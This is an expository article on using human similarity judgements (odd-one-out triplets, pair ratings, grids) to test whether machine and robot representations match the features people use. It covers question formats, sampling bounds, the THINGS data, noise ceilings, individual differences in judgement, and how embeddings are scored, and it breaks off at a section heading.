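# Similarity judgements as a test of whether people and machines group things by the same features

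## Features, representations and the idea of a proxy task

A similarity judgement is a person's answer about which of several things are most alike. Psychologists have long collected such answers to study how people organise what they perceive and know. Computer scientists and roboticists now compare people's answers with a machine's to find out whether the machine groups things by the same properties that people use. The comparison matters because a machine can do a task correctly on familiar examples while depending on properties that its users would consider irrelevant.

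*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on teaching robots through similarity judgements, gives the example of a household robot that brings its owner a mug of coffee. The owner cares how high the mug travels above the table and how far it stays from a laptop. Suppose the robot's neural network learned from recorded movements in which the arm happened to bend sharply at the elbow whenever the mug was low. The network could then sort every recording into good and bad by the angle of the elbow, without computing height, and nobody checking the results would notice. At a lower table, the same elbow angle no longer puts the mug at the same height above the table, so the robot carries it at the wrong level. Researchers call such an accidental link a spurious correlation. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 100 papers, attributes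 many failures of robot learning to a mismatch between what the person attends to and what the robot's network has learned.

### The basic terms

A feature is a property by which items can be alike or differ. Some features are either present or absent. The glossary *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024) gives "has wings" as a feature of birds. In robotics a feature is more often a quantity, such as the distance from the robot's gripper to the table.

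A representation is the internal description of an input that a person or machine uses when judging or acting, and it leaves out most of the input. Someone watching the robot takes in colours, sounds and motion, but judges the movement by something closer to "low, and near the laptop". The robot starts from different inputs, such as joint angles and camera images, and its network condenses them in its own way.

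In a neural network, the representation is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that places each item as a point in a space. Items that the network treats as alike lie close together. The individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. Many models of word meaning use 300 of them per word, and according to Reilly and colleagues, none of the 300 corresponds by itself to anything like colour or disgust. So an engineer can't expect to find one number in the mug-carrying network that stands for height, though the network may still represent height. Gary Lupyan and Evelina Fedorenko, who contributed to the glossary, objected to its stress on readable dimensions because word embeddings predict people's judgements of meaning so well without them.

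Representational alignment is the degree to which two representations agree. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes how the idea appears under many names in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning, and divides a typical study into five parts that the researcher controls. For the mug, the data would be a set of recorded movements, and the two systems would be the owner and the network. The measurements would be the owner's answers and the network's internal activity. The researcher works out an embedding from each, and an alignment function turns the two embeddings into one number.

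For robots, Bobu and colleagues propose a formal definition of that number. Write $\phi_H$ for the function that turns the person's observations $\mathbf{o}_H$ into the person's representation, and $\phi_R$ for the robot's counterpart, which works on the robot's observations $\mathbf{o}_R$. Then alignment is

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R) - \phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H)\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \dim(\Phi_R).$$

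The sum runs over situations $\mathbf{s}$ that both parties observe. $F$ is a linear transformation, so it can only stretch, shrink and mix the numbers in the robot's representation. The first term measures the difference that remains between the robot's representation and the person's after the best such transformation. The second adds a penalty $\lambda$, set by the designer, for every number in the robot's representation, to discourage the inclusion of irrelevant details.

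Suppose the owner's representation consists of height and laptop distance. A robot whose embedding holds height, laptop distance and elbow angle scores well, because $F$ can drop the elbow angle and recover the other two exactly, leaving a penalty of only $3\lambda$. A robot that holds only the elbow angle has a penalty of just $\lambda$ for its embedding's size, but no $F$ can recover height and laptop distance from that angle across all tables and laptops. $F$ is deliberately restricted to linear transformations. Raw camera images also contain the mug's height, in a sense, but extracting it takes a complicated function and a lot of data, and a robot that still has to do this has hardly learned what its owner cares about.

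The problem with this definition is that nobody can write down $\phi_H$. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that psychologists treat people as black boxes and infer their representations from behaviour, so the practical question is which behaviour to collect.

### Why researchers do not just ask for a list

Engineers have written lists of features for robots by hand for years, but a list can leave out something that matters. The owner of the mug could presumably name the table and the laptop, but may not think of the cat until the robot carries hot coffee over it. Bobu and colleagues consider it impossible to specify in advance everything a person may care about. The *SIRL* paper adds that people cannot always spell out their representation or break it into parts that they could teach one at a time.

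Psychologists who ask people to list the properties of things have met a related difficulty. Reilly and colleagues note that such lists favour whatever is easy to put into words and vary with the vocabulary of the person and the language. In *The semantic richness of abstract concepts*, Recchia and Jones (2012), who collected such lists, warn against reading them as a verbatim record of what is in the mind. They treat the lists as evidence of regularities in how people describe concepts.

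People do know something about their own criteria. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weight participants said they gave each attribute with the weight that best explained their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Parents choosing among schools did worse. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the correlation between reported and revealed weights averaged only 0.39 over seven attributes, and in about 16% of choices the parents' stated weights would have led them to a different school. In both papers, though, participants reported weights for attributes they had been given, which is easier than listing the attributes themselves, and robot designers worry most about attributes missing from the list.

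An owner can answer a similarity question without listing any features. *SIRL* argues that two movements that agree in height and laptop distance will seem alike to the owner even if the arm takes quite different paths, while two that differ in even one feature that matters will seem different, however closely the joints agree. Enough answers should therefore show which differences matter to the owner. The owner doesn't have to supply numbers either. People are better at relative judgements ("these two are closer than those two") than at rating similarity on a scale or simply deciding whether two things are similar, so Bobu and colleagues show three movements at a time.

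A third item also gives people a respect in which to compare the other two, which a pair alone cannot do. In the glossary's example, knives and guns are similar as weapons but very different as kitchen implements. If the third item is a spoon, the knife probably goes with the spoon, but if it is a pillow, the knife probably goes with the gun. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* accounts for this by defining the similarity of two images as the probability that people put them together as the third image varies. Each new third image makes a different feature relevant, so many questions together cover a whole range of features.

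Asking about similarity may also suit the way people think. *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark that tests embeddings of images and text against human comparisons, cites research in which people judging similarity gave more weight to how the parts of a thing relate to one another than to its surface features. It concludes that comparing pairs is a natural task rather than an artificial one designed for annotators.

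### What "proxy task" means

Bobu and colleagues call the similarity question a proxy task, meaning a simple task that stands in for the one of real interest because its answers should reveal the same representation. In the robot example, the task of real interest is getting the owner coffee, and sorting movements is the proxy. The phrase already had a different meaning in machine learning, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

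In self-supervised learning, a network trains without human labels by solving a task whose answers come from the data. *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning* (2023) lists "pretext", "surrogate" and "proxy" as names for such a task. In a typical one, the network receives a rotated photograph and works out the rotation. The hope is that learning to do this makes the network form a useful representation of the objects in the picture. *Evolutionary Machine Learning meets Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes the second stage, in which engineers reuse or adjust that representation for the task they want to solve. Proxy tasks in robotics include reconstructing a camera image and predicting what will happen after a movement.

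Here the network solves the task and no user takes part. The difference is clearest when the network's task is itself about similarity. In contrastive learning, engineers train a network to place some items close together and others far apart, commonly by making altered copies of an image and counting the copies as alike. The engineers' choice of alterations determines what "alike" means, and that choice may be sensible but have nothing to do with laptops. When the owner of the mug does the sorting, the owner's sense of likeness determines what counts as alike. The owner's answers can then be used to train a network or, as in most of the studies on vision and language models, to test an existing one.

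Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions use the phrase in yet another way, again for a task that people solve. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals together with a simulated AI's explanations. In the proxy task, participants predicted whether the AI would judge that a meal exceeded a certain share of fat. In the actual task, other participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice available. The proxy results did not carry over to the actual task. People who predicted the AI's judgement preferred and trusted explanations that gave examples, while people who judged the fat content themselves preferred and trusted explanations that listed ingredients. The experiment shows that an easy substitute can mislead even when it looks almost identical to the task it replaces, but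 it is not direct evidence against similarity judgements because it did not include any.

### Alike, preferred and valued

A similarity question differs from a question about preference, and it is useful to separate them because the owner's preferences about the mug can change with the situation. On some days the owner wants the mug close to the table because it is a favourite and might slip. On others, the owner wants plenty of clearance because steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's vision. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, but a small espresso can go right beside it to leave the rest of the table free.

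Roboticists express such wishes as a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it fits what a person wants. In the simplest case the rule here would be

$$R = a \times \text{height} + b \times \text{laptop distance}.$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ change from day to day, and can even change sign, but the features are still height and laptop distance. When an owner says "I prefer this movement", the answer depends on both the features and the weights, and on a day when $b$ is close to zero, the owner's answers will give little evidence that laptops ever matter. The judgement "these two are alike" should depend on the features alone, so a robot could learn the features once and then learn each day's weights quickly. It is less certain how cleanly people can separate the two questions. *Aligned Machine* mentions theories of comparison that distinguish impersonal judgement from personal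 preference but assume that both use the same mental mechanism, and some participants in *SIRL* reported that they struggled to trade one feature off against another, which involves weighting them.

Two people can share a representation but have different values. They can both see a robot's movements in terms of height and distance from a laptop, yet want opposite things. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) therefore call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for getting a machine to respect human values, and they collect judgements of similarity and value separately. They consider it helpful because if a person scolds a robot for stealing candy, the robot ought to avoid other acts that the person would regard as similar, and it needs the person's sense of similarity to do so.

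Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, make the stronger claim that without shared concepts, a machine will misread what people want. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food. When Rane and colleagues simulated this in small mazes, an algorithm that inferred only the walker's rewards confidently made the same mistake. An algorithm that also inferred whether the walker understood the passages found the true preference. This is a reason to study representations before values, although even a perfect match in representation would not determine what the machine does with it.

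### The inference in four premises

Studies of similarity judgements usually end in a score for how well a machine's answers match people's. To get from a high score to the conclusion that the machine uses the features that matter to people, and will go on using them in actual work, one needs four premises:

1. People's similarity answers reflect the features that matter to them.
2. The answers stay the same when the researcher puts the question another way.
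3. A machine that reproduces the answers uses the same features.
4. Agreement on the proxy task carries over to real tasks and new items.

Premise 1 concerns only people. Bobu and colleagues state a strong form of it, that two behaviours will be "similar if and only if their representations are similar". A counterexample would be an owner who sorted the robot's movements by how graceful they looked but in daily life cared only about spills.

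Premise 2 is included because a similarity judgement always depends on the question asked. Reilly and colleagues hold that calling two things close in meaning makes no sense without saying in which space. If people group movements one way when they pick the odd one out and another way when they rate pairs on a scale, a machine could match one set of answers but not the other, and it would be unclear which set reflected what the owner cares about.

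Premise 3 moves the argument from the machine's answers to its inner workings. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that very different procedures can produce identical output, as when two algorithms return the same sorted list. On recordings where elbow and height always go together, the robot that tracks elbows would give the owner's answers without having the owner's features. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) raises a related worry in its subtitle, "When the Best-Fitting Model Isn't the Right One".

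Premise 4 extends the result beyond the laboratory. The owner judged a few hundred movements on a screen, with nothing at stake and time to replay them. The robot will work in a kitchen, with objects that were not in any of the questions.

Some purposes don't need the whole argument. A manufacturer who only wants a robot to do what its owner would have chosen could drop the claim about shared features, provided the robot's choices match the owner's in the kitchen. But people usually expect that match to hold at a table the robot has never seen because they think the robot attends to the right things, and that reason depends on premise 3.

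## How people are asked, and how far they agree

A researcher can find out what a person considers alike by asking for a number, a choice or an arrangement of things on a screen. Each format relies on a different assumption about the person. The format also determines how many questions a study needs and what counts as a good score.

### Question formats and what they assume

In the most direct format, people see two items and rate how similar they are, for instance from 1 to 7. This assumes that people use the scale in the same way, although one person's 5 may be another's 3. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) points out a further assumption, that people can tell how similar two items seem to them. But pair judgements need fewer questions, because a set of items contains far fewer pairs than triplets. *Alignment with human representations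 supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) used more than 425,000 pair judgements from 1,200 people on six sets of 120 images, or about ten judgements for each pair within a set.

The odd-one-out task needs no rating scale. If someone shown a cat, a dog and a candelabra picks the candelabra, they have judged the cat and dog to be more alike than the cat and candelabra, and more alike than the dog and candelabra. The task assumes that people compare all three pairs before they choose.

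A related format fixes one item as a reference and asks which of two others is more similar to it. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares language models with people, uses this format for words. Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in the supplement to *VICE*, suspect that the reference influences the answer. A person might pick its most prominent feature and ask only which candidate has more of it, so if the reference were a fire engine, they might simply choose the redder candidate. An odd-one-out question has no reference item, and a single feature is less likely to settle all three pairs. The researchers therefore think the odd-one-out task makes people consider more features, though they present this as speculation.

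*Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020) extends the reference format to a grid. Participants see one photograph surrounded by eight others and click the one most like the central photograph, then the second most like it. Roads and Love chose this size because most participants found it easy and it balanced speed against noise. But if a reference narrows people's attention to one feature, it presumably does so here too.

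In the multi-arrangement task, people move images around a screen so that more similar images are closer together. One arrangement of 20 images gives a distance for each of the 190 pairs. Four equally dissimilar images can't all be placed the same distance apart on a flat screen, so participants arrange the images many times. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed a dataset in which 1,682 people each arranged 20 faces over about 50 trials.

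*Aligned Machine* shows two pairs and asks which pair is more alike. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, avoid such questions because people find them hard to answer accurately. A person has to compare the absolute sizes of two differences that may have nothing in common. In an example from *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019), it is easier to say whether red is more like purple or green than to say which pair is more alike, red and green or a cow and a fish.

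Psychologists also use other formats. In *What does perceived similarity measure?*, Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025) compared eight, including sorting items into piles and two reaction-time tasks.

### Why nobody asks every question

Much of the research on vision models relies on THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. The number of different triplets that such a set contains is

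$$\binom{1854}{3} = \frac{1854 \times 1853 \times 1852}{6} \approx 1.06 \text{ billion}.$$

The other formats lead to very different totals for the same objects.

| Question | Possible questions | What one answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| How alike are A and B? | 1.7 million | a number |
| Which of three is the odd one out? | 1.06 billion | 2 comparisons |
| Is A closer to B or to C? | 3.2 billion | 1 comparison |
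| Which of two pairs is more alike? | 1.5 trillion | 1 comparison |
| Which two of eight are most like A? | about 6 × 10²⁴ | 13 comparisons |

Most of the answers are redundant. If people place a cat near a dog and far from a candelabra, we can guess how they will compare a wolf with all three. Jamieson and Nowak worked out how redundant the answers are, assuming that each object is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions and that people's answers follow the distances between these points without error.

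Suppose $k$ objects already have known positions in a $d$-dimensional space, and the researcher wants to add another. The answers must at least establish the order of its distances to the $k$ known objects. Geometry rules out most of the $k!$ conceivable orders. For any two known objects, B and C, the points equally far from both form a boundary, and the answer to "closer to B or to C?" shows which side of it the new object is on. Together, these boundaries cut the space into roughly $k^{2d}/(2^d d!)$ regions, each corresponding to one possible order. Each answer can at best halve the number of regions left, so finding the right one takes at least on the order of $d \log k$ answers. Placing all $n$ objects therefore takes at least on the order of $dn \log n$ answers.

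For the 1,854 objects in THINGS and the 66 dimensions that researchers eventually found for them, $dn \log_2 n$ is about 1.3 million. The result shows only how the number of answers needed grows, because the proof leaves a constant factor open and real answers contain errors. Still, it is feasible to collect millions of answers but not a billion.

A study can get close to this minimum only if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. Jamieson and Nowak proved that if researchers choose questions at random, they need to ask nearly every possible question to reconstruct every comparison exactly. An object's position depends on the few boundaries closest to it, and a random selection will probably miss some of those.

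Most studies only need to predict how people would answer a new question, so a few mistakes on near-ties do little harm. According to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), on the order of $nd \log n$ random triplets are enough for accurate prediction. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, analysed the more realistic case in which each answer has some chance of being reversed. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable choice for a large study, though it is impractical for exact reconstruction.

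Newer methods of analysis also handle missing similarities better. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, describe a method that finds the underlying dimensions without filling in the missing values. In simulations this worked better than estimating them first. The method also recovered stable dimensions from a word-association network in which only 1.27% of word pairs were linked. Recovery got worse when the dimensions overlapped heavily, so sparse data are more of a risk when each item has a bit of every feature.

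Getting more information from each question also saves effort. On the grid of Roads and Love, the first choice ranks above seven other images and the second above the remaining six, which gives 13 comparisons in a median of 8.3 seconds. These comparisons are not independent, because the display has only 56 possible outcomes. It can therefore provide at most about as much information as six yes-or-no answers, compared with about 1.6 for an odd-one-out question.

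Roads and Love used a computer to choose grids from the more than $10^{36}$ that their 50,000 photographs could form. A random grid might surround a fire engine with a banana, a squid, a tiara and other unrelated things, and people's choices would then be arbitrary. The computer fitted three embeddings to the answers collected so far, estimated where they were most uncertain, and picked new grids that should reduce the uncertainty most. It repeated this after each new round of answers. The full dataset has 384,277 grids from 5,572 people. Because these are not a fair sample of all grids, a model's score on them is weak evidence of how it would do on random ones.

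### Setting up a study

The first step, choosing the items, can already favour people or machines. Roads and Love began with 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. From each category, they chose the photograph that a particular neural network was most likely to classify correctly. Such photographs are easy for networks and may show them at their best in a comparison with people. *Aligned Machine* randomly paired words from an existing list. This kept earlier experts' opinions out of the benchmark, but it means that many questions compare one pair of unrelated words with another.

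Studies differ in what they tell people to judge. In the original THINGS task, people chose the object that seemed to them the odd one out. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026) used three more specific versions of the task for 190 objects. In one, people were told to judge appearance, with the suggestion that they think about size, colour and shape. In another, they judged what the objects are for and how one would interact with them, and in the third, where one would expect to find them. *Material fictions* (2026), a study of photorealistic and AI-generated images, asked people to compare images only by material.

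Specific instructions make answers easier to interpret, but they also supply part of the answer. If a researcher tells the owner of the coffee-carrying robot to compare movements by height, the researcher can no longer learn from the answers whether the owner cares about height. An open question avoids this problem, but two people may then choose different criteria without saying so.

Practice questions let people get used to the task before their answers count. *Material fictions* gave 15 of them before each session of 96. Many studies also include catch trials, which are questions with an obvious answer, to check whether people are paying attention. The *Variable codebook Levels*, which documents a set of odd-one-out data, labels practice questions, breaks and catch trials separately so that analysts can filter them out. Roads and Love included four catch trials in each session of 50 grids.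 In these, one of the surrounding images was the mirror image of the one in the middle, and anyone paying attention should choose it first. They discarded sessions with an average grade below one half, gave less weight to those with middling grades, and invited only the most reliable participants back.

The interface should make it easy to correct a slip and hard to answer without looking. Participants in *Material fictions* selected an image with the arrow keys and confirmed with another key, and participants in Roads and Love's study could undo a click before submitting. Placing the images in random positions also helps, because a person who always presses the same button then produces noise rather than a false pattern. Jamieson and Nowak cite research in which people found triplet questions easy but extremely tedious, and bored people make mistakes. Sessions are usually short. A session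 of *Aligned Machine* has 25 questions, and a session in Roads and Love's study takes about ten minutes.

Most participants come from websites that pay for small tasks, so they have signed up for dull work and may want to finish it fast. *Aligned Machine* instead recruited unpaid volunteers through social media. Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues justify pooling participants' answers by assuming that everyone in the population shares one mental representation, and mention the alternative that representations vary at random within and between people.

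Finally, a researcher has to decide whether to ask any question more than once. Without repetition, nobody can tell how well a perfect model would do, though it can look wasteful when there are a billion questions to choose from. Asking several people the same question shows how far they agree, and asking one person twice shows how stable that person's answers are.

### The THINGS odd-one-out data

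For the first release of THINGS answers, workers in the United States judged triplets in blocks of 20 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They could do as many blocks as they liked, for half a cent per answer and ten cents for each completed assignment. The researchers kept 5,301 of the 5,526 workers, excluding those who repeatedly answered too fast or who, over at least 200 questions, chose the same position on the screen more than 40% of the time. Under the fairly lenient speed rule, a block counted as too fast if at least a quarter of the answers took under 0.8 seconds and half took under 1.1 seconds.

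These workers gave 1.46 million answers, covering about 0.14% of all triplets. An embedding fitted to these answers already predicted new ones nearly as well as possible. The researchers kept collecting because the number of dimensions in the embedding, then 49, was still growing with the amount of data. By extrapolating this growth, they expected the number to reach about 66.5 with 4.5 to 5 million answers and to level off at about 67.5.

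In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) found 66 dimensions using 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people. This embedding predicted individual answers no better than the earlier, smaller one (64.1% against 64.6%), but it drew finer distinctions. For example, a dimension that had mixed plants with the colour green split in two, and one for desserts appeared where there had been only food. So a study that needs a single score can stop collecting answers much earlier than one meant to identify which features people use.

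### The noise ceiling

An accuracy of 64% sounds poor until one knows how much people disagree. The noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach, given that disagreement. Muttenthaler, Zheng and colleagues explain it with two triplets. In one, 20% of people choose the first object, 30% the second and 50% the third. A model that has to give one answer can do no better than always choose the third, and it will match half the people. In the other triplet the shares are 10%, 80% and 10%, and the best model matches 80%. Over both triplets the ceiling is 65%. In general, if $p_t(k)$ is the share of people who choose object $k$ in triplet $t$, then over $T$ triplets

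$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_k p_t(k).$$

For the first release, the researchers picked 1,000 random triplets and collected 25 answers to each. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues give the resulting ceiling as 67.22%, with an uncertainty of 1.04 points. Guessing gives 33.3%, which leaves a gap of about 34 points between chance and the ceiling. A model at 50% covers about half of that gap, and the embedding, at 64%, covers about nine-tenths.

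This method slightly overestimates the ceiling, as Hebart, Contier and colleagues note, because it uses the same sample to pick the most popular answer and to measure its popularity. For example, if 25 people guessed at random, the most popular object would get about 43% of the votes by luck, rather than a third. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* avoids this problem by checking one person's answer against the majority answer of the other 29 people who judged the same triplet. This procedure underestimates the ceiling, because 29 people sometimes produce the wrong favourite. It gave 67.8%, while the direct method gave between 67.7% and 68.9% in the three samples that Hebart, Contier and colleagues report, so the bias must be small and a ceiling of about 68% is well supported.

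This ceiling applies when a model is scored against single answers. Nearly every THINGS triplet went to just one person, so a model that makes the most popular choice still loses a point whenever that person was in the minority. *Cat, Rat, Meow* scores models against the majority answer instead. Each of its 2,555 word triplets has at least 17 answers, from a pool of 1,322 raters. A perfect model could come close to 100%, even when the majorities are narrow. A score of 65% would thus be nearly perfect on THINGS but mediocre on *Cat, Rat, Meow*, where guessing gives 50%.

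### Aligned Machine and the effect of low agreement

*Aligned Machine* shows what can go wrong when a benchmark lacks a noise ceiling. Its 115 participants each chose the more similar of two pairs 25 times, giving 2,875 answers to 872 different questions. Of these, 100 used only words, 100 only images, and 672 a mixture. The researchers then tested 12 embedding models, seven for text and five that handle both text and images. Each model chose the pair whose two embeddings pointed in the more similar direction. The best text model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, agreed with people 69% of the time, and the others did worse. The models for text and images scored between 52% and 57% overall. *Aligned Machine* concludes that embeddings reflect human judgement only partially and that this can cause persistent errors in search and recommendation systems.

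But people hardly agreed with each other either. For 161 questions with exactly two answers, the two people made the same choice in 52.8% of cases, and tossing coins would give 50%. *Aligned Machine* expresses this as a kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} \approx \frac{0.528 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.056.$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. With only 161 questions, 52.8% is statistically indistinguishable from coin tossing. For questions with exactly three answers, kappa was 0.077.

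*Aligned Machine* attributes the low values partly to the even split between the two options, because this would raise the agreement expected by chance. With two options, an even split actually makes chance agreement as low as possible. The paper also stresses that 75.7% of the questions with several answers had a majority, but any question with an odd number of answers has one, even if everybody guesses.

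The 75 questions with 11 or more answers allow a better estimate. If a share $p$ of people choose the second pair, the variance of their answers is $p(1-p)$, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when they split evenly. The mean over these 75 questions was 0.2000. Coin tossing would give about 0.227 with 11 answers, so people did agree a little. A model that always makes the more popular choice matches a share of people equal to

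$$\max(p, 1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} - p(1-p)}.$$

No model could match individual people's answers to these questions more than about 72% of the time. A model does best by giving the more common answer to each question, and with a mean variance of 0.2000, the average share of people who give that answer can't exceed $0.5 + \sqrt{0.05}$. The share may be lower, because questions differ in how evenly they divide people. Variances calculated from eleven answers are also about a tenth too low, and correcting them lowers the limit to as little as 67%.

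Whether 69% is a good score therefore depends on what the models had to match, and *Aligned Machine* describes this in two ways. Its description of the method compares each model with the individual participant's recorded choice, but the caption of the chart that breaks results down by question type compares models with the majority and counts a tie as half a match. If 69% refers to individual choices, the best model is close to the limit, and most of the remaining 31% comes from people disagreeing with each other. If it refers to majorities, the model has more room to improve, although even a perfect model would miss some by chance because each text question has only about nine answers. For example, if every question divided the population 72 to 28, a sample of nine people would have the same majority as the population about 92% of the time. The best model's score is below that, though with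 just 100 text questions its margin of error is about nine points either way.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison between types of question. Models for text and images did better on questions with images alone (59% to 64%) than on questions that mixed the two (52% to 56%), and *Aligned Machine* takes this as evidence that links between words and pictures are harder for them. But the image questions had about ten answers each and the mixed ones only 1.4, so the "majority" on a mixed question was usually one person. If people were again divided 72 to 28, a model that made the more popular choice on 70% of questions would match a majority of nine people 67% of the time, but a single person only 59%. This eight-point difference is about as large as the gap that *Aligned Machine* found, so the gap may reflect the number of answers rather than anything about the models. The same models'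 even lower scores on text can't be explained this way, because the text questions had about nine answers each.

The low agreement matters least for comparisons between models on the same questions, since the same noise affects every model's score. But it makes a score below 70% weaker evidence of a fault in the embeddings.

### When people really differ

A question can split 60 to 40 because everyone is unsure and chooses one option six times out of ten, or because 60% of people always choose one option and 40% always choose the other. The noise ceiling for pooled answers is 60% in both cases, but in the second, a model with information about each person could be right every time. *Aligned Machine* treats disagreement as a sign of diverse perspectives, but no participant answered the same question twice, so its data can't distinguish diversity from indecision.

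Hebart, Contier and colleagues did repeat questions for THINGS. The ceiling was 86.34% within one person, compared with about 68% between people. They consider 86% an upper bound because the questions were repeated only 16 to 20 triplets later, when people might still have remembered their first answer. Even so, the 18-point difference suggests that much of the disagreement in THINGS is not carelessness. Some triplets allow more than one sensible answer. Given a knife, a table and a candelabra, one person may group the knife with the candelabra because both are made of metal, and another may group the knife with the table because both are used for meals.

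In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave each of 1,799 people one animal or politician and asked which of two others was more like it, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Everyone answered 36 questions twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, while the reliability between people averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62%. They conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree.

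That conclusion needs some care because, with two options, the average agreement between all pairs of people in a large group can't fall noticeably below 50%, whatever they answer. A value of 33% must therefore measure something other than plain agreement, and one can't simply subtract the 50% from the 88%. The stronger evidence is that people fell into groups with similar answers across many questions. Marti and colleagues used a statistical model biased towards few groups that allowed each person the observed amount of inconsistency. With 100 people per concept, they still found 5 to 13 groups for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians. They estimate that at least ten to thirty variants of common concepts exist in the population. Participants also overestimated how many others would answer as they did, so an engineer who designs a robot around personal intuition about what is similar may overestimate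 how many people share that intuition.

Higashi used data from about 20,000 people to study how their judgements differ. People may share the same dimensions but give them different weights, as when one person attends more to the age of a face and another to its shape. They may also disagree about which end of a dimension is better, or have personal reactions to particular items that no shared dimension explains. To distinguish these cases, Higashi built models that allowed each kind of difference in turn and tested them on people whose data had not been used to fit them.

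For faces, letting the weights differ between people was enough to account for their disagreement in most datasets. In one set of odd-one-out questions, a model of the average person predicted 58.8% of answers. After it had seen 20 answers from an individual, it predicted 65.0% of that person's other answers. On faces new to the model, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.9%. These improvements show that the disagreement was not just noise. The improvement was smaller where raters already agreed closely.

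By contrast, when people rated how much they liked artworks, about 28% were on the opposite side from the population on the scale from abstract to figurative, although this share was much smaller when other people rated the same works. But preferences can reverse from one person to another in a way that similarity judgements can't.

Pooled answers can therefore describe an average that matches no actual person. This matters little to a researcher who compares vision models with people in general, but it matters for a kitchen robot that serves one owner. If owners differ mainly in how much weight they give each feature, engineers could learn the features from a crowd and then ask the owner a few dozen questions to estimate those weights. This approach fails if the owner cares about a feature that the crowd's answers didn't reveal.

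## Turning the answers into a score

Most of the vision networks in these studies turn an image into an embedding and cannot answer questions, so researchers have to work out the network's odd one out from the embeddings of three images. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues did this in 2022 with a short calculation that later studies have copied.

### From three embeddings to a choice

Suppose a person and a machine each represent a toy by two numbers. The first is positive for red and negative for blue, and the second is positive for a ball and negative for a cube.

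| Toy | Person (colour, shape) | Machine (colour, shape) |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Red cube | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| Blue ball | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |

The person and the machine both rely only on colour and shape, but the person gives more weight to shape and the machine gives more to colour. In a real study, researchers can observe only the person's choices, not the numbers that produce them.

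The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, drawn as arrows from the origin:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}.$$

The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the person's two balls, it is $(1\times(-1) + 2\times 2)/(\sqrt5\times\sqrt5) = 3/5$.

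| Pair | Toy left over | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball, blue ball | Red cube | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Red ball, red cube | Blue ball | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Red cube, blue ball | Red ball | −1 | −1 |

In each column, the closest pair has a cosine of 0.6, and the remaining toy is the odd one out. That is the red cube for the person and the blue ball for the machine. The zero-shot score is the share of triplets in which the person and the machine have the same odd one out, so it is zero for this single triplet.

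The score records only which pair is most similar. If colour has size $a$ and shape has size $b$ in an embedding, the cosine between the two balls is $(b^2-a^2)/(b^2+a^2)$, and the cosine between the two red toys is its negative. The two balls are therefore the most similar pair whenever $b$ exceeds $a$, so a machine that gives shape slightly more weight than colour scores the same on this triplet as one that gives shape twenty times the weight of colour.

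A researcher also has to choose which layer of the network to take the embedding from, because each layer produces its own. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that the last layers matched people's judgements best. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, they tested the final layer and the one before it, and reported the better score. This gave those classifiers a small advantage over networks scored on only one layer.

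### Probabilities instead of a single choice

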